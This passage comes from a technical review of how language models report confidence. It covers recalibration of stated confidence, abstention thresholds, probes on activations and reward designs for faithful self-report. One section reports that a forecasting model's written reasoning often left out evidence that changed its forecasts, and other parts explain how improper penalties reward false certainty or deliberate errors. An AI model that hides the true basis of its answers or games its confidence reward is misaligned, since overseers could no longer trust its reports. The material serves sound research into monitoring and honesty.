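|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 | 0.018 | 0.533 | 0.631 |
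| GPT-4o | 0.266 | 0.001 | 0.546 | 0.746 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.159 | 0.032 | 0.559 | 0.681 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.187 | 0.005 | 0.604 | 0.703 |

The AUROCs support the predictive view much less than the calibration errors do. GPT-4o's recalibrated confidence has almost no calibration error, yet it ranks a right answer above a wrong one only slightly more often than chance. Accuracy hardly rose with the label, so most of the recalibrated confidence values must lie close to the model's average accuracy. GPT-4o therefore resembles the hypothetical model that attaches "60%" to everything.

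Stated confidence was better at predicting abstention. The labels from the first phase helped predict which questions each model would decline in the second, even after the researchers controlled for token probability, difficulty and question content. Adding the labels raised pseudo-R², a measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1, by 0.035 to 0.064. The labels also helped in the fourth phase, though the improvement for DeepSeek was only 0.002. Recalibrated labels still independently improved the predictions in every case.

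A report can predict when a model will abstain without being a good predictor of its errors. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions in the second phase, but its accuracy rose only from 63.7% on all the questions to 69.1% on those it still answered. The result is much more useful for predicting what a model will do than for catching its mistakes. It also doesn't show that stated confidence causes abstention. The steering experiment did provide causal evidence, since it moved Gemma's abstention rate between 66.5% and 7.0%, but the researchers changed internal confidence in that experiment.

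Other models' reports predict errors better. Yang and colleagues asked three open models for their confidence before they answered, and compared it with the share of 100 attempts that succeeded. Isotonic recalibration lowered the squared error in 20 of 21 combinations of model and dataset. After recalibration, gpt-oss-20b's stated confidence matched or beat a probe on all seven datasets. The probe did better on all seven for OLMo 3 7B and on five for Qwen3-8B. This evidence suggests that developers have to check how useful self-reports are for each model separately.

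### Turning a probability into a decision

Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong one costs 9, and abstaining scores 0. If p is the chance of being right, the expected value of answering is

p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9

which is positive only if p is above 0.9. For a penalty of λ, the threshold is λ/(1 + λ).

If a stated confidence of 0.95 is accurate, answering has an expected gain of 0.5. But if held-out data show that such answers are right only 70% of the time, as in the example above, the expected value is 0.7 − 2.7 = −2, and the system should abstain. None of the corrected figures in the example reaches 0.9, so the system should abstain on all 500 questions. If it used the stated figures instead, it would answer the 200 questions marked 0.95 and lose 400 points.

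With a penalty of 2, the threshold is two thirds. Every stated figure is above that, so a system that used the stated figures would answer everything, get 314 right and 186 wrong, and score −58. With the corrected figures, it would answer only the questions marked 0.95 and score 140 − 120 = 20, a gain of 78 points with no change to the model.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* points out that a well-calibrated model can still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never changes what it does. Current models are poor at acting on their confidence. Wang and colleagues told ten models the penalty for a wrong answer, from 0.1 to 100, and let them abstain. The penalty barely affected how often they did. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports the same result in 11 frontier models, which almost never abstained even at a penalty of 100.

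The models in the fourth phase of the Kumaran experiment did abstain more as the threshold rose. Their task was easier because the prompt gave the threshold, so they did not need to work it out from a penalty. Even so, Gemma's abstention rate hardly changed with the threshold until the researchers tried 20 rewordings and chose the one that produced the most abstention at the highest threshold.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models and also found that wording mattered more than the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should have increased it.

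It is therefore safer to have software outside the model compare its confidence with the threshold. When Wang and colleagues did this with the models' stated confidence, all ten models lost fewer points on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. At penalties of 10 or more, Gemini 3 Flash's penalty-adjusted score rose from −0.517 to −0.169 and GPT-5-nano's from −0.688 to −0.004. None of the ten scored above zero, the score for never answering. Wang and colleagues did not recalibrate the stated confidence, and Gemini 3 Flash's averaged 0.89 with a calibration error of 0.50. Recalibration would probably have prevented most of the remaining losses, if only by making the models abstain on nearly every question.

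### Labels and changing questions

Recalibration needs labelled data, so someone has to collect questions like those the system will face and check the model's answers. A modest number of questions can be enough. Moon applied a threshold of 0.75 to OLMo 3 7B's P(True) scores and measured the result on a scale where always abstaining scores 0. The raw scores gave −0.887. Recalibration with 100 labelled questions improved this to −0.042, with 200 to 0.023, and with all 2,540 to 0.036. P(True) comes from token probabilities, so the figures for stated confidence could differ, but the procedure is the same.

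Defenders can add that rival methods also need labels, since researchers train probes for correctness on answers that someone has checked. This is a fair reply for trivia questions, but a weaker one when checking an answer takes an expert a week, which is often when people most want a confidence figure.

The questions may also change after the developer has fitted the correction, which commonly makes calibration worse, as *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes. Moon fitted a correction on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, which ranges from popular to obscure subjects. At a threshold of 0.75, the system answered 29% of the questions and did worse than if it had always abstained, probably because a correction learned on easier questions produces confidence estimates that are too high on harder ones. A correction fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA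 was too cautious instead, but at a threshold of 0.5 it still beat the "I abstain" instruction.

The thermometer comparison is weakest when the subject changes. We know from physics why a thermometer that worked in the kitchen will also work in the garden. We have no such explanation for why a model's confidence reports are accurate on trivia, so it is hard to know on which other subjects they will be unreliable.

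One reply is to keep checking a sample of live answers and refit the correction regularly. Another is to give more weight to the old questions that resemble the new ones. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, this reweighting can work if the old data cover every kind of question now in use and the chance of a right answer to each kind has not changed.

Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, correct confidence scores without labels for the new questions. They train a probe on old, labelled questions to predict whether the model's answer is correct, run it on the new questions, and fit the isotonic correction to its predictions instead of to checked answers. They tested this with token-based scores from two 3-billion-parameter models when the difficulty, task or subject changed. The average squared error was 4.9% to 16.4% lower than with a correction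 fitted on the old labels. In a further test on harder maths problems, the method helped one model but not the other.

Using the probe directly gave an even lower error in all six main settings, which partly supports the case for reading a model's internals. Dey and colleagues reply that a system may accept only a single score, or that the probe may take too much compute to run on every answer but not to run once, for fitting.

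### Differences that the scores never expressed

Correcting a confidence score cannot add information that the score lacks. Dey and colleagues imagine a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, with all its errors coming from confusing minutes with hours. The model is perfectly calibrated, but nobody could tell from the scores alone which answers are wrong, even though someone who read the questions could predict every error.

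They express this as a formula. If P is the original score, τ(P) the corrected score and q(P) the real accuracy of answers with score P, then

expected squared error = N + I + average of (τ(P) − q(P))²

N is the part of the error that nobody could predict from the available information. I is the part that someone could predict from that information but not from the score. Recalibration affects only the last term. If the model in the example had given every answer 0.9, correcting this to 0.8 would reduce the squared error from 0.17 to 0.16. The remaining 0.16 all comes from hidden information, and relabelling the score cannot remove it.

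Some real models come close to this. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

The defender answers that such reports fail the position's own test, so nobody should rely on them to choose between answers. Better models may pass it. In the ConfidenceBench results, Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range of confidence figures, and its answers were right more often when the figure was higher. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite put nearly all of its answers either near 25% or between 80% and 100%. Even a score that hardly changes between answers has some use after recalibration, because it gives the model's average accuracy, which may be enough to decide whether to use the model for a task.

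A fixed threshold can be unreliable when many scores lie close together. In one test by Dey and colleagues, a system accepted any answer with a score of at least 0.9 and sent the rest to a reviewer. After they refitted the correction applied to the scores, the highest score fell from 0.900015 to 0.899516, and the system went from accepting 73% of answers to accepting none. They also compared setting a threshold on the original scores with setting one on corrected scores, using the same number of labelled answers for each. The original scores led to lower average losses in 23 of 24 settings. A developer who only needs to decide which answers to accept may therefore do better to skip the correction and choose the threshold from past results.

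## The case for reading a model's internals instead

Recalibration cannot add information that a model's stated confidence lacks, but the model's activations may contain it. Supporters of the second position think the activations often do, and would estimate correctness from them instead of asking the model for an estimate. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, describe overconfidence as "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". If they are right, when a model states 90% confidence in a wrong answer, its activations may contain a much lower estimate.

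### How to train and test a probe

Training a probe for correctness requires questions with checkable answers and access to the model's activations. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, gave Qwen3-4B 444 programming problems and recorded its activations at the last token of each prompt, before it wrote any code. Each layer gives 2,560 numbers per problem. The model then wrote its solutions, and automatic tests labeled 178 of them as passes and the rest as failures.

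A linear probe multiplies each of the 2,560 numbers by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts only w and b to reduce a penalty, which is −log p for each solution that passes and −log(1 − p) for each that fails. With natural logarithms, the penalty for a failed solution is 2.30 if the probe gave it a 90% chance of passing and 0.92 if the probe gave it 60%.

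Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) use a simpler recipe in *No Answer Needed*. They average the activations over the questions a model got right, do the same for those it got wrong, and take the difference as the direction for correctness. A new question's score is its distance along that direction from the midpoint μ of the two averages:

w = μ(right) − μ(wrong)

score = (h − μ)·w / |w|

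Suppose a model had two activations instead of thousands, with averages of (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. The direction is (2, 0) and the midpoint is (2, 1). A new question with activations (2.5, 4) scores 0.5, slightly on the side of the right answers. The second activation doesn't affect the score because its average is the same for right and wrong answers.

With thousands of weights and a few hundred examples, a probe can fit its training data by coincidence, so the researcher has to test it on questions it was not trained on. Di Cicco held out a fifth of the problems, trained on the rest, and repeated this with 50 random splits. Each time, Di Cicco chose the layer using only the training problems, because picking the layer that does best on the test problems would inflate the result. The average AUROC was 0.881.

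A good held-out score doesn't show what the probe has learned. Longer prompts tend to describe harder problems, and prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657. When Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from every activation and retrained the probe, it still scored 0.842. Other cues, such as the topic of the problem, may account for some of the remaining performance.

### Forecasts of news events

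Sarfati and colleagues, from the companies Goodfire and Eternis, tested Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B with extra training in forecasting. One question was where a rapper charged with a terror offence would have his first court hearing. Most prompts included five news articles. The model wrote out its reasoning, then gave an answer and the probability that the answer was right. It answered 302 test questions ten times each, and another model compared the answers with what happened.

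The main probe combined activations from layer 21 across the prompt and the written reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues also trained probes on two open GLM models, which had no special training in forecasting:

| Model | Calibration error, probe | Calibration error, stated | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.768 | 0.669 |
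| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.783 | 0.691 |

The forecaster's stated probabilities were nearly accurate below 0.5 but much too high above it. Forecasts stated at 0.93 came true 70% of the time, and those stated at 0.75 only 44% of the time. The probe's estimates stayed close to the true frequency over the whole range.

However, the forecaster's stated probabilities ranked its forecasts as well as the probe did, so this result doesn't show that the activations held information about correctness that the probabilities lacked. Recalibration might have removed most of the difference in calibration error, but Sarfati and colleagues did not include recalibrated forecasts in this comparison. They also seem to have chosen the probe's layer and type using results on the test questions, which probably overstates the probe's performance a little.

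The GLM results are better evidence for the position because the probes also ranked forecasts better, and the researchers chose the probes using separate validation questions. Some of the reasoning that the GLM-4.7-Flash probe read already contained a draft answer. Excluding that reasoning reduced the probe's advantage in AUROC to 0.055, with a confidence interval that included zero. After a similar check for stated probabilities that appeared early, the GLM-4.5-Air probe's advantage was 0.110 and clearly above zero.

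The forecaster's probe remained better calibrated than the stated forecasts on unfamiliar news sources. The probe's calibration error was 0.064 on questions from Sky Sports, against 0.089 for the stated forecasts, and 0.140 against 0.178 on questions from Al Jazeera. The AUROC of the stated forecasts fell to 0.587 on Al Jazeera, which made them nearly useless for ranking.

Sarfati and colleagues tested recalibrated statements in mathematics, on a version of Qwen3-8B that they had trained to state calibrated confidence. On 580 answers to competition problems, the probe had an AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.865 for token probability, the best alternative. But recalibrated stated confidence had a lower calibration error than the probe, at 0.125 against 0.143. A developer would choose the probe here to rank answers, but could keep using the model's recalibrated stated confidence to get accurate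 percentages.

### Evidence missing from the written reasoning

The same researchers tested whether the forecaster's written reasoning reflects the evidence behind its forecasts. They removed one news article at a time from the prompts, which gave 1,303 comparisons. In 460 comparisons, the average stated probability moved by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it normally does between runs of the same prompt, so someone comparing the two explanations would not have learned that the article mattered.

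The 23% figure is rough. Each average came from three runs, so chance may account for some of the shifts in probability. The researchers also measured changes in the reasoning by the overlap of words and characters, a method that could miss a short but important change.

A probe followed changes in the forecasts more closely than the reasoning text did. Changes in the probe's output had a rank correlation of 0.565 with changes in stated probability, compared with 0.215 for changes in the reasoning text. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the first also covers 489 tests in which the researchers added a misleading article. In the 107 cases where the reasoning did not change, the probe moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time.

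Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a lie detector, which seems too strong. The probe can show that an article mattered only if the prompt is rerun without it, and that rerun already shows the change in the forecast. The model also usually mentioned the misleading articles when it relied on them. It adopted and cited the false evidence on 81.2% of questions, and adopted it without mentioning it on only 2.5%.

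### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for the reason why internal estimates and stated figures differ. They trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. On unseen questions, the probes for Qwen2.5-7B explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence. They then compared the directions of the two probes, w and v, by the cosine of the angle between them:

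cosine = w·v / (|w| |v|)

A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 means they are perpendicular, and −1 means they are opposite. The cosine stayed below 0.04 in every layer. In the example with two activations, the direction for correctness was (2, 0). If the direction for stated confidence were (0, 1), the model could move from "50% sure" to "95% sure" by raising only the second activation, which would leave the correctness score unchanged.

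Unrelated directions in a large space normally have a cosine near zero. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 3,584 activations per layer, two random directions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. If the model based its stated confidence directly on its estimate of accuracy, one might expect a much higher cosine. But even when two directions are perpendicular, activations along them may rise and fall together from question to question.

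Miao and Ungar checked for this by removing the ten directions that best predicted accuracy. The probe for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power, which is better evidence of separation than the cosine alone. The separation may not hold for every model or way of asking, since the confidence ratings from Gemma that Kumaran and colleagues studied predicted correctness moderately well.

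The wording of the prompt made a large difference in Miao and Ungar's tests. They calculated new directions for confidence and accuracy from the average activations at high and low levels of each. The cosine between these directions reached 0.26 when the prompt asked only for a rating, but fell as low as −0.63 when it asked the model to rate its confidence and then solve the problem. They call this "reasoning contamination", but the name is a little misleading because they read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The request for both tasks was apparently enough to cause the change.

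Their correction uses a probe and steering together. The probe first reads the activations at the end of the question and predicts the model's chance of success. After isotonic recalibration, this prediction becomes the target, the figure the model ought to state. The researchers then steer the model while it states its confidence:

h′ = h + α·v

For this step, v is the average difference in activations between high and low ratings of the same question. They obtained these ratings with prompts that encouraged boldness or caution. The number α sets the steering strength. They tried strengths from −2 to 2 on validation questions and recorded the average stated confidence at each, so they could look up the strength for any target. On competition maths problems, for example, Mistral 7B's stated confidence averaged 64.7% without steering and 51.4% at a strength of −0.5. A question with a target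 of 51% would get a strength of about −0.5. The model solves the problem in a separate run without steering, so steering doesn't reduce its accuracy.

On those maths problems, calibration error fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral 7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. Miao and Ungar did not compare this with recalibrated stated confidence, which would have been harder to beat. The steered figure is at best a copy of the probe's prediction, and they averaged 50 steered replies per question to get it. A developer who only needs a number could show the probe's prediction with far less computation. Under the third position, developers would train the model to state its internal estimate without steering.

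### Predicting success before the answer

A probe that works at the end of the prompt can predict a failure before anyone pays for the attempt. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained such probes for maths and coding problems. They use them to choose the model with the highest value of

predicted chance of success − λ × cost

where λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose λ is 0.3, a strong model costs 1 and a cheap one 0.2. If their predicted chances on an easy problem are 0.95 and 0.90, they score 0.65 and 0.84, and the cheap model gets the problem. If the chances on a harder problem are 0.80 and 0.30, they score 0.50 and 0.24, and it goes to the strong one. On a standard set of maths problems, this method matched the best single model's accuracy of 92% and cut the cost by about 70%. On a harder set of only 30 problems, the saving was 37%.

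Predicting whether a model will answer correctly becomes harder when it reasons for longer. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20b from low to high, its accuracy on maths rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the AUROC of a linear probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more complex probe reached 0.76, recovering most of the loss. The decline may occur because longer reasoning corrects some of the errors that a probe could have predicted at the start.

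Forecasts seem to depend less on the written reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues reached an AUROC of about 0.76 with probes at the end of the prompt, before the forecaster had written any reasoning. When they made a larger version of the forecaster answer without reasoning, it gave its usual answer on 67% of the questions.

### Access, labels and difficulty

Users and outside evaluators who cannot see a model's activations would depend on its developer to run a probe and share the result. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) offers a partial solution. Its probes on one model also detected invented content in other models' text when that text was run through the probed model. This suggests that the probes mostly detected general signs of false statements. Such a probe is useful for checking facts, but it provides no information about the internal state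 of the model that wrote the text.

Probes also need labelled answers, though perhaps not many. Cencerrado and colleagues got good results on trivia with 160 examples, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of 48,540.

A more serious objection is that the probe may only learn which questions are hard. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They predicted each model's success from its own activations and from those of another model that had read the same question. On the full test sets, the other model's activations usually predicted success about as well. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports a similar result for models trained to predict correctness. Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama 3 70B's correctness better than Llama did.

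Ashuach and colleagues point out that the models were right and wrong on mostly the same questions, which could hide any private information. When they looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. Lugoloobi and colleagues report that their probes predicted a model's failures better than human difficulty ratings did, so the probes had not simply learned what people find hard.

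A defender of reading internals can reply that a good estimate of difficulty helps catch errors wherever it comes from. But the defender then gives up much of the original argument, which was that the internals contain information about the model itself that its reports leave out. The evidence for that claim is modest.

### Comparison with other outputs

Stated confidence is easy to beat, and activations compare less well with a model's other outputs. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) used 50 labelled questions to find a direction for correct answers in each of 12 models' activations. On three tests of knowledge, this direction did worse than the best method based on the model's output for the answer letters in all 36 combinations of model and test, by 3.4 to 26.0 points. But it did better in 11 of the 12 models on TruthfulQA, a set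 of questions that invite common misconceptions.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, tested how much activations add to a predictor that already uses the question, the answer text, token probabilities and agreement between samples. For Llama 3.1 8B, adding activations raised the AUROC by 0.004 on an open-ended cybersecurity task and by 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. The open-ended task left little room for improvement because the answer alone predicted another model's errors with an AUROC of 0.98. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for output confidence removed an average of 60.3% of the signal from probes across 14 models.

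Defenders of reading internals can reply that activations still carry some signal, which could catch confident errors that outputs miss. None of this is a reason to trust a model's stated confidence. But anyone who can read activations can usually read token probabilities too, so it makes sense to try those first and add a probe if it improves the results.

### New material and missing reasons

Some probes fail on unfamiliar data. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that every detector it tested did no better than chance on such data. In tests by Cencerrado and colleagues, a direction learned from trivia worked on questions about cities, famous people and Olympic medals, where it beat stated confidence, but was close to useless on school maths problems.

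Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, suspect that probes learn shortcuts such as the length of an answer. To prevent this, they added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was correct. Each answer appeared equally often with the correct and the incorrect word, so its length alone could not predict the label. Probes trained this way on trivia beat ordinary ones in five of six tests on new question sets, though their AUROCs on those sets were only 0.57 to 0.74. The two kinds of probe also read activations at different tokens, which may explain part of the difference. Stated confidence can also become less reliable on new material, as it did on the Al Jazeera questions.

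Finally, a probe gives a number without reasons. An unsure forecaster can report that the articles disagree about a date, which a reader can check, but a probe's output of 0.4 includes no such claim. The usual reply is that stated reasons may not be the real ones, as when the forecaster's explanation stayed the same after an influential article was removed.

Researchers can also run a probe repeatedly while a model reasons, to see when the probe's estimate changes. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe applied 48 tokens into the reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, predicted with an AUROC of 0.758 whether the eventual answer would be right. Predictions from simple features of the text scored 0.515, but across questions the probe did not beat every method that used only the visible text. A reviewer could use a sudden drop in the estimate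 to choose which step to examine, but would still have to work out what went wrong.

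## The case for training models to report themselves faithfully

People who hold the third position would change the model so that it states its internal confidence accurately, rather than read that confidence from its activations. They think the gap between stated and internal confidence is a reporting fault that further training can reduce. If they are right, anyone could learn from a reply what now takes a probe or ten repeated samples to find out.

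### Two statements of the aim

Yona and colleagues start from the problem that a model can avoid errors only by also withholding many correct answers. If a model has 60% internal confidence in each of 100 answers, and 60 are right, they would have it give all 100 and say that it is unsure of each. They define a hallucination as a confident error, so a wrong answer with a suitable hedge no longer counts. The model still makes the 40 errors, but the reader knows to check the answers.

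They argue that this is feasible because a model already contains everything needed to compute its own state, but not everything needed to determine facts about the world. A model could learn to detect an internal confidence of 0.6 and hedge accordingly, whether or not 0.6 is its true chance of being right. They expect that this ability would also help agents decide when to look something up.

They also expect difficulties. Post-training tends to make models overconfident and may erase part of the signal the reports should express. And a single number doesn't show whether the model is unsure because the question is ambiguous or because it doesn't know the fact.

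In the essay *Introspective Interpretability*, Belinda Li (2026) wants models to explain much more than their confidence. For example, if a medical model diagnoses acid reflux partly because the user suggested it, its explanation should say so. Li calls a model introspective if it meets three conditions. Its explanations must match what it does or computes. The match must be causal, so that training the model to ignore users' suggestions would also change what it says about them. Finally, the model must have privileged access, meaning that it explains itself better than another model could with the same resources and the same view of its inputs and outputs.

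Li expects that training a model to explain itself will take fewer examples than training an outside explainer, because the model already has access to its own computations. A model that can both reason and explain itself might also combine these skills to answer questions about itself that it wasn't trained on. Li counts work on training models to report their shortcomings as part of the same research programme. Li acknowledges that the evidence so far comes from narrow tasks. Most of it concerns confidence.

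### A reward for accurate confidence

To train a model to state accurate confidence, a developer needs a reward that the model cannot increase by exaggerating. Suppose an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states a confidence of q. Once software has checked the answer, it deducts the squared error, which is (1 − q)² if the answer was right and q² if it was wrong. The average deduction is

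L(q) = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

To find the q that makes this smallest, take the slope:

dL/dq = −2p(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)q = 2(q − p)

The slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the deduction is smallest at q = p. Multiplying out the first formula shows how much a misstatement costs:

L(q) = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

If a model's answer has a 0.7 probability of being correct and the model states 0.7, its average loss under squared-error scoring is 0.21, which it can't reduce without a better answer. If it states 0.95, its average loss is 0.2725. The increase of 0.0625 is the square of the 0.25 by which it overstated its confidence, and understating by the same amount, at 0.45, would increase the loss equally.

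Some other penalties that look reasonable would train the model to misreport its confidence. For example, if the software deducted the plain error instead of its square, a model with a 0.7 chance of being right would lose 0.42 on average by stating 0.7 but only 0.30 by stating 1, so it would learn to claim certainty. Statisticians call a penalty proper if stating the true probability minimises the average penalty. The squared error is proper, and is the Brier score for a single answer.

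The formula does not include the model's internal state. The model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia and says it is 95% sure is always wrong, so it loses 0.9025 each time and would lose nothing by stating 0%. The reward therefore trains it to state lower confidence, even though its internal confidence, measured by repeated samples, is as high as it can be. A reward for faithfulness would train it to state higher confidence. The two rewards agree where the model's internal confidence is well calibrated and conflict most over errors it makes consistently.

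### Reinforcement learning with the combined reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to a question, software scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. For reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, the usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wild guess costs nothing under this rule, and neither does false confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared error from the usual score:

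R = y − (q − y)²

where y is the usual score. A right answer stated at 90% earns 0.99, a wrong one at 90% earns −0.81, and a wrong one at 10% earns −0.01.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the squared error alone, a model could avoid every penalty by giving answers that are sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. With the combined reward, a model that states its true chance p of being right receives p − p(1 − p), or p², on average. That is 0.49 for an answer with a 70% chance of being right and 0 for a deliberate error, so the model always gets a higher average reward by choosing the answer more likely to be right.

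Damani and colleagues point out that some proper penalties can sometimes reward a model more for a deliberately wrong answer than for its best answer. The logarithmic penalty is one, because it has no upper limit. A model with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average if it gave its best answer and stated 50%, but 0 if it gave a wrong answer on purpose and stated 0%.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that each require facts from two paragraphs, and they removed one or both of those paragraphs from many of the questions. The model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and then a confidence. They compared it with a version trained on correctness alone, and tested both on six other tasks, including trivia, mathematics and science:

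| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The version trained on correctness has the calibration error and AUROC of a model that always reports certainty. Recalibration could have lowered its stated confidence to match its accuracy, but could not have raised its AUROC above 0.50. Training with the combined reward raised the AUROC with little or no loss of accuracy, which is the best argument for training reports rather than correcting them afterwards. The trained reports also ranked answers better than a linear probe on the final layer of the correctness-trained version, which had an AUROC of 0.55. Average token probability ranked answers slightly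 better than the trained reports, with an AUROC of 0.72, but its calibration error was 0.36.

The improvement came mostly from the reward rather than the written analysis. When the researchers asked the version trained on correctness to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the version trained with the combined reward to skip the analysis, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09.

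A calibration error of 0.21 on other tasks is still large. On those tasks, the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers tended to add up to more than 1, which is inconsistent. In a separate experiment on mathematics, the reward cut calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, but a second full-size model trained only to judge the answers had the same error and a much better AUROC (0.78 against 0.67). *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the same reward and also has the model state its confidence during its reasoning.

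### Too few examples of low confidence

Reinforcement learning can only score confidence figures that the model states, and most models seldom state low ones. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled replies to maths problems from three open models and found that fewer than 5% stated a confidence below 0.5. The figures were just as concentrated among wrong answers. When they trained Qwen3-8B with the combined reward, its calibration error fell but its AUROC did not rise. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on one set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

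They trace the problem to how training adjusts the probability of each figure. In a simplified model of the process, the push towards a figure is

π(u − J)

where π is how often the model states the figure, u is its average score and J is the average score over all figures. Suppose a model is right half the time and states either 95% or 50%. By the squared error, 95% scores −0.4525 and 50% scores −0.25, so the model ought to switch to 50%. If it already states 50% half the time, the push towards that figure is 0.051. If it does so in only 2% of replies, the push is 0.004, about a thirteenth as strong. A habit of overconfidence therefore slows its own correction.

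As a remedy, Wang, Luo and colleagues propose a round of ordinary fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 replies to each question and give each reply a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the reply's own result, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the right ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, so the average is still 0.6. They pick equal numbers of replies for every target. The model learns only the confidence figure from wrong replies, so that it does not learn their faulty reasoning. This improved calibration and discrimination across 16 benchmarks under five methods of reinforcement learning.

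A shortage of low confidence targets also ruined an attempt to train stated confidence without reinforcement learning. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Jon-Paul Cacioli tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state in one reply the confidence that would otherwise be estimated from ten. Cacioli sampled ten replies to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set the target confidence by how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. To avoid teaching the model wrong answers, the preregistered plan was to keep only the questions whose most common reply was right. This left 1,107 questions, of which 963 had a target of 95%. After training, the model stated near-maximum confidence in 98% of its replies, and its AUROC had fallen from 0.554 to 0.509. Under the preregistered rules, the project had failed and should have stopped.

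Cacioli then put the other 893 questions back, and the AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774. A copy trained on the same targets in shuffled order scored 0.501, so the gain did not come from practising the format. The trained reports also did better than a measure based on token probabilities (0.701) but worse than a probe on a middle layer of the original model (0.837), so the reports still left out some of the information in the activations.

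The rescued model has clear defects. Nearly all its replies give a confidence of either 5% or 95%, but answers marked 95% were right only 77% of the time and those marked 5% were right 22% of the time. Its accuracy on trivia fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. Accuracy fell just as far with the filter in place, so the wrong answers in the training data are probably not the main cause. The result needs repeating because it comes from one small model, one training run and a change made after the planned test had failed.

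Despite the paper's title, its targets measure success rather than consistency. If all ten replies gave the same wrong answer, the target was 5%, and the squared-error reward would also favor low confidence in that case. A faithful report of the model's consistency would have been close to 100%.

### Training reports to match internal confidence

A developer can instead reward the model for matching a measure of its internal confidence. Jenane, Walha and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on Qwen2.5-7B in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026). They sampled several replies to each trivia question and measured how much the replies differed in meaning. Using answers that another model had checked, they fitted a curve that turns this measure into a probability of error. One copy of the model got a higher reward the closer its stated uncertainty was to that probability. Another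 copy got a squared-error reward for predicting whether its answer was wrong. Both copies judged answers written beforehand, so the training could not make the answers worse.

| Reward | Calibration error, trivia | AUROC, trivia | Calibration error, school maths | AUROC, school maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.157 | 0.834 | 0.333 | 0.669 |
| Match to internal measure | 0.072 | 0.815 | 0.032 | 0.667 |

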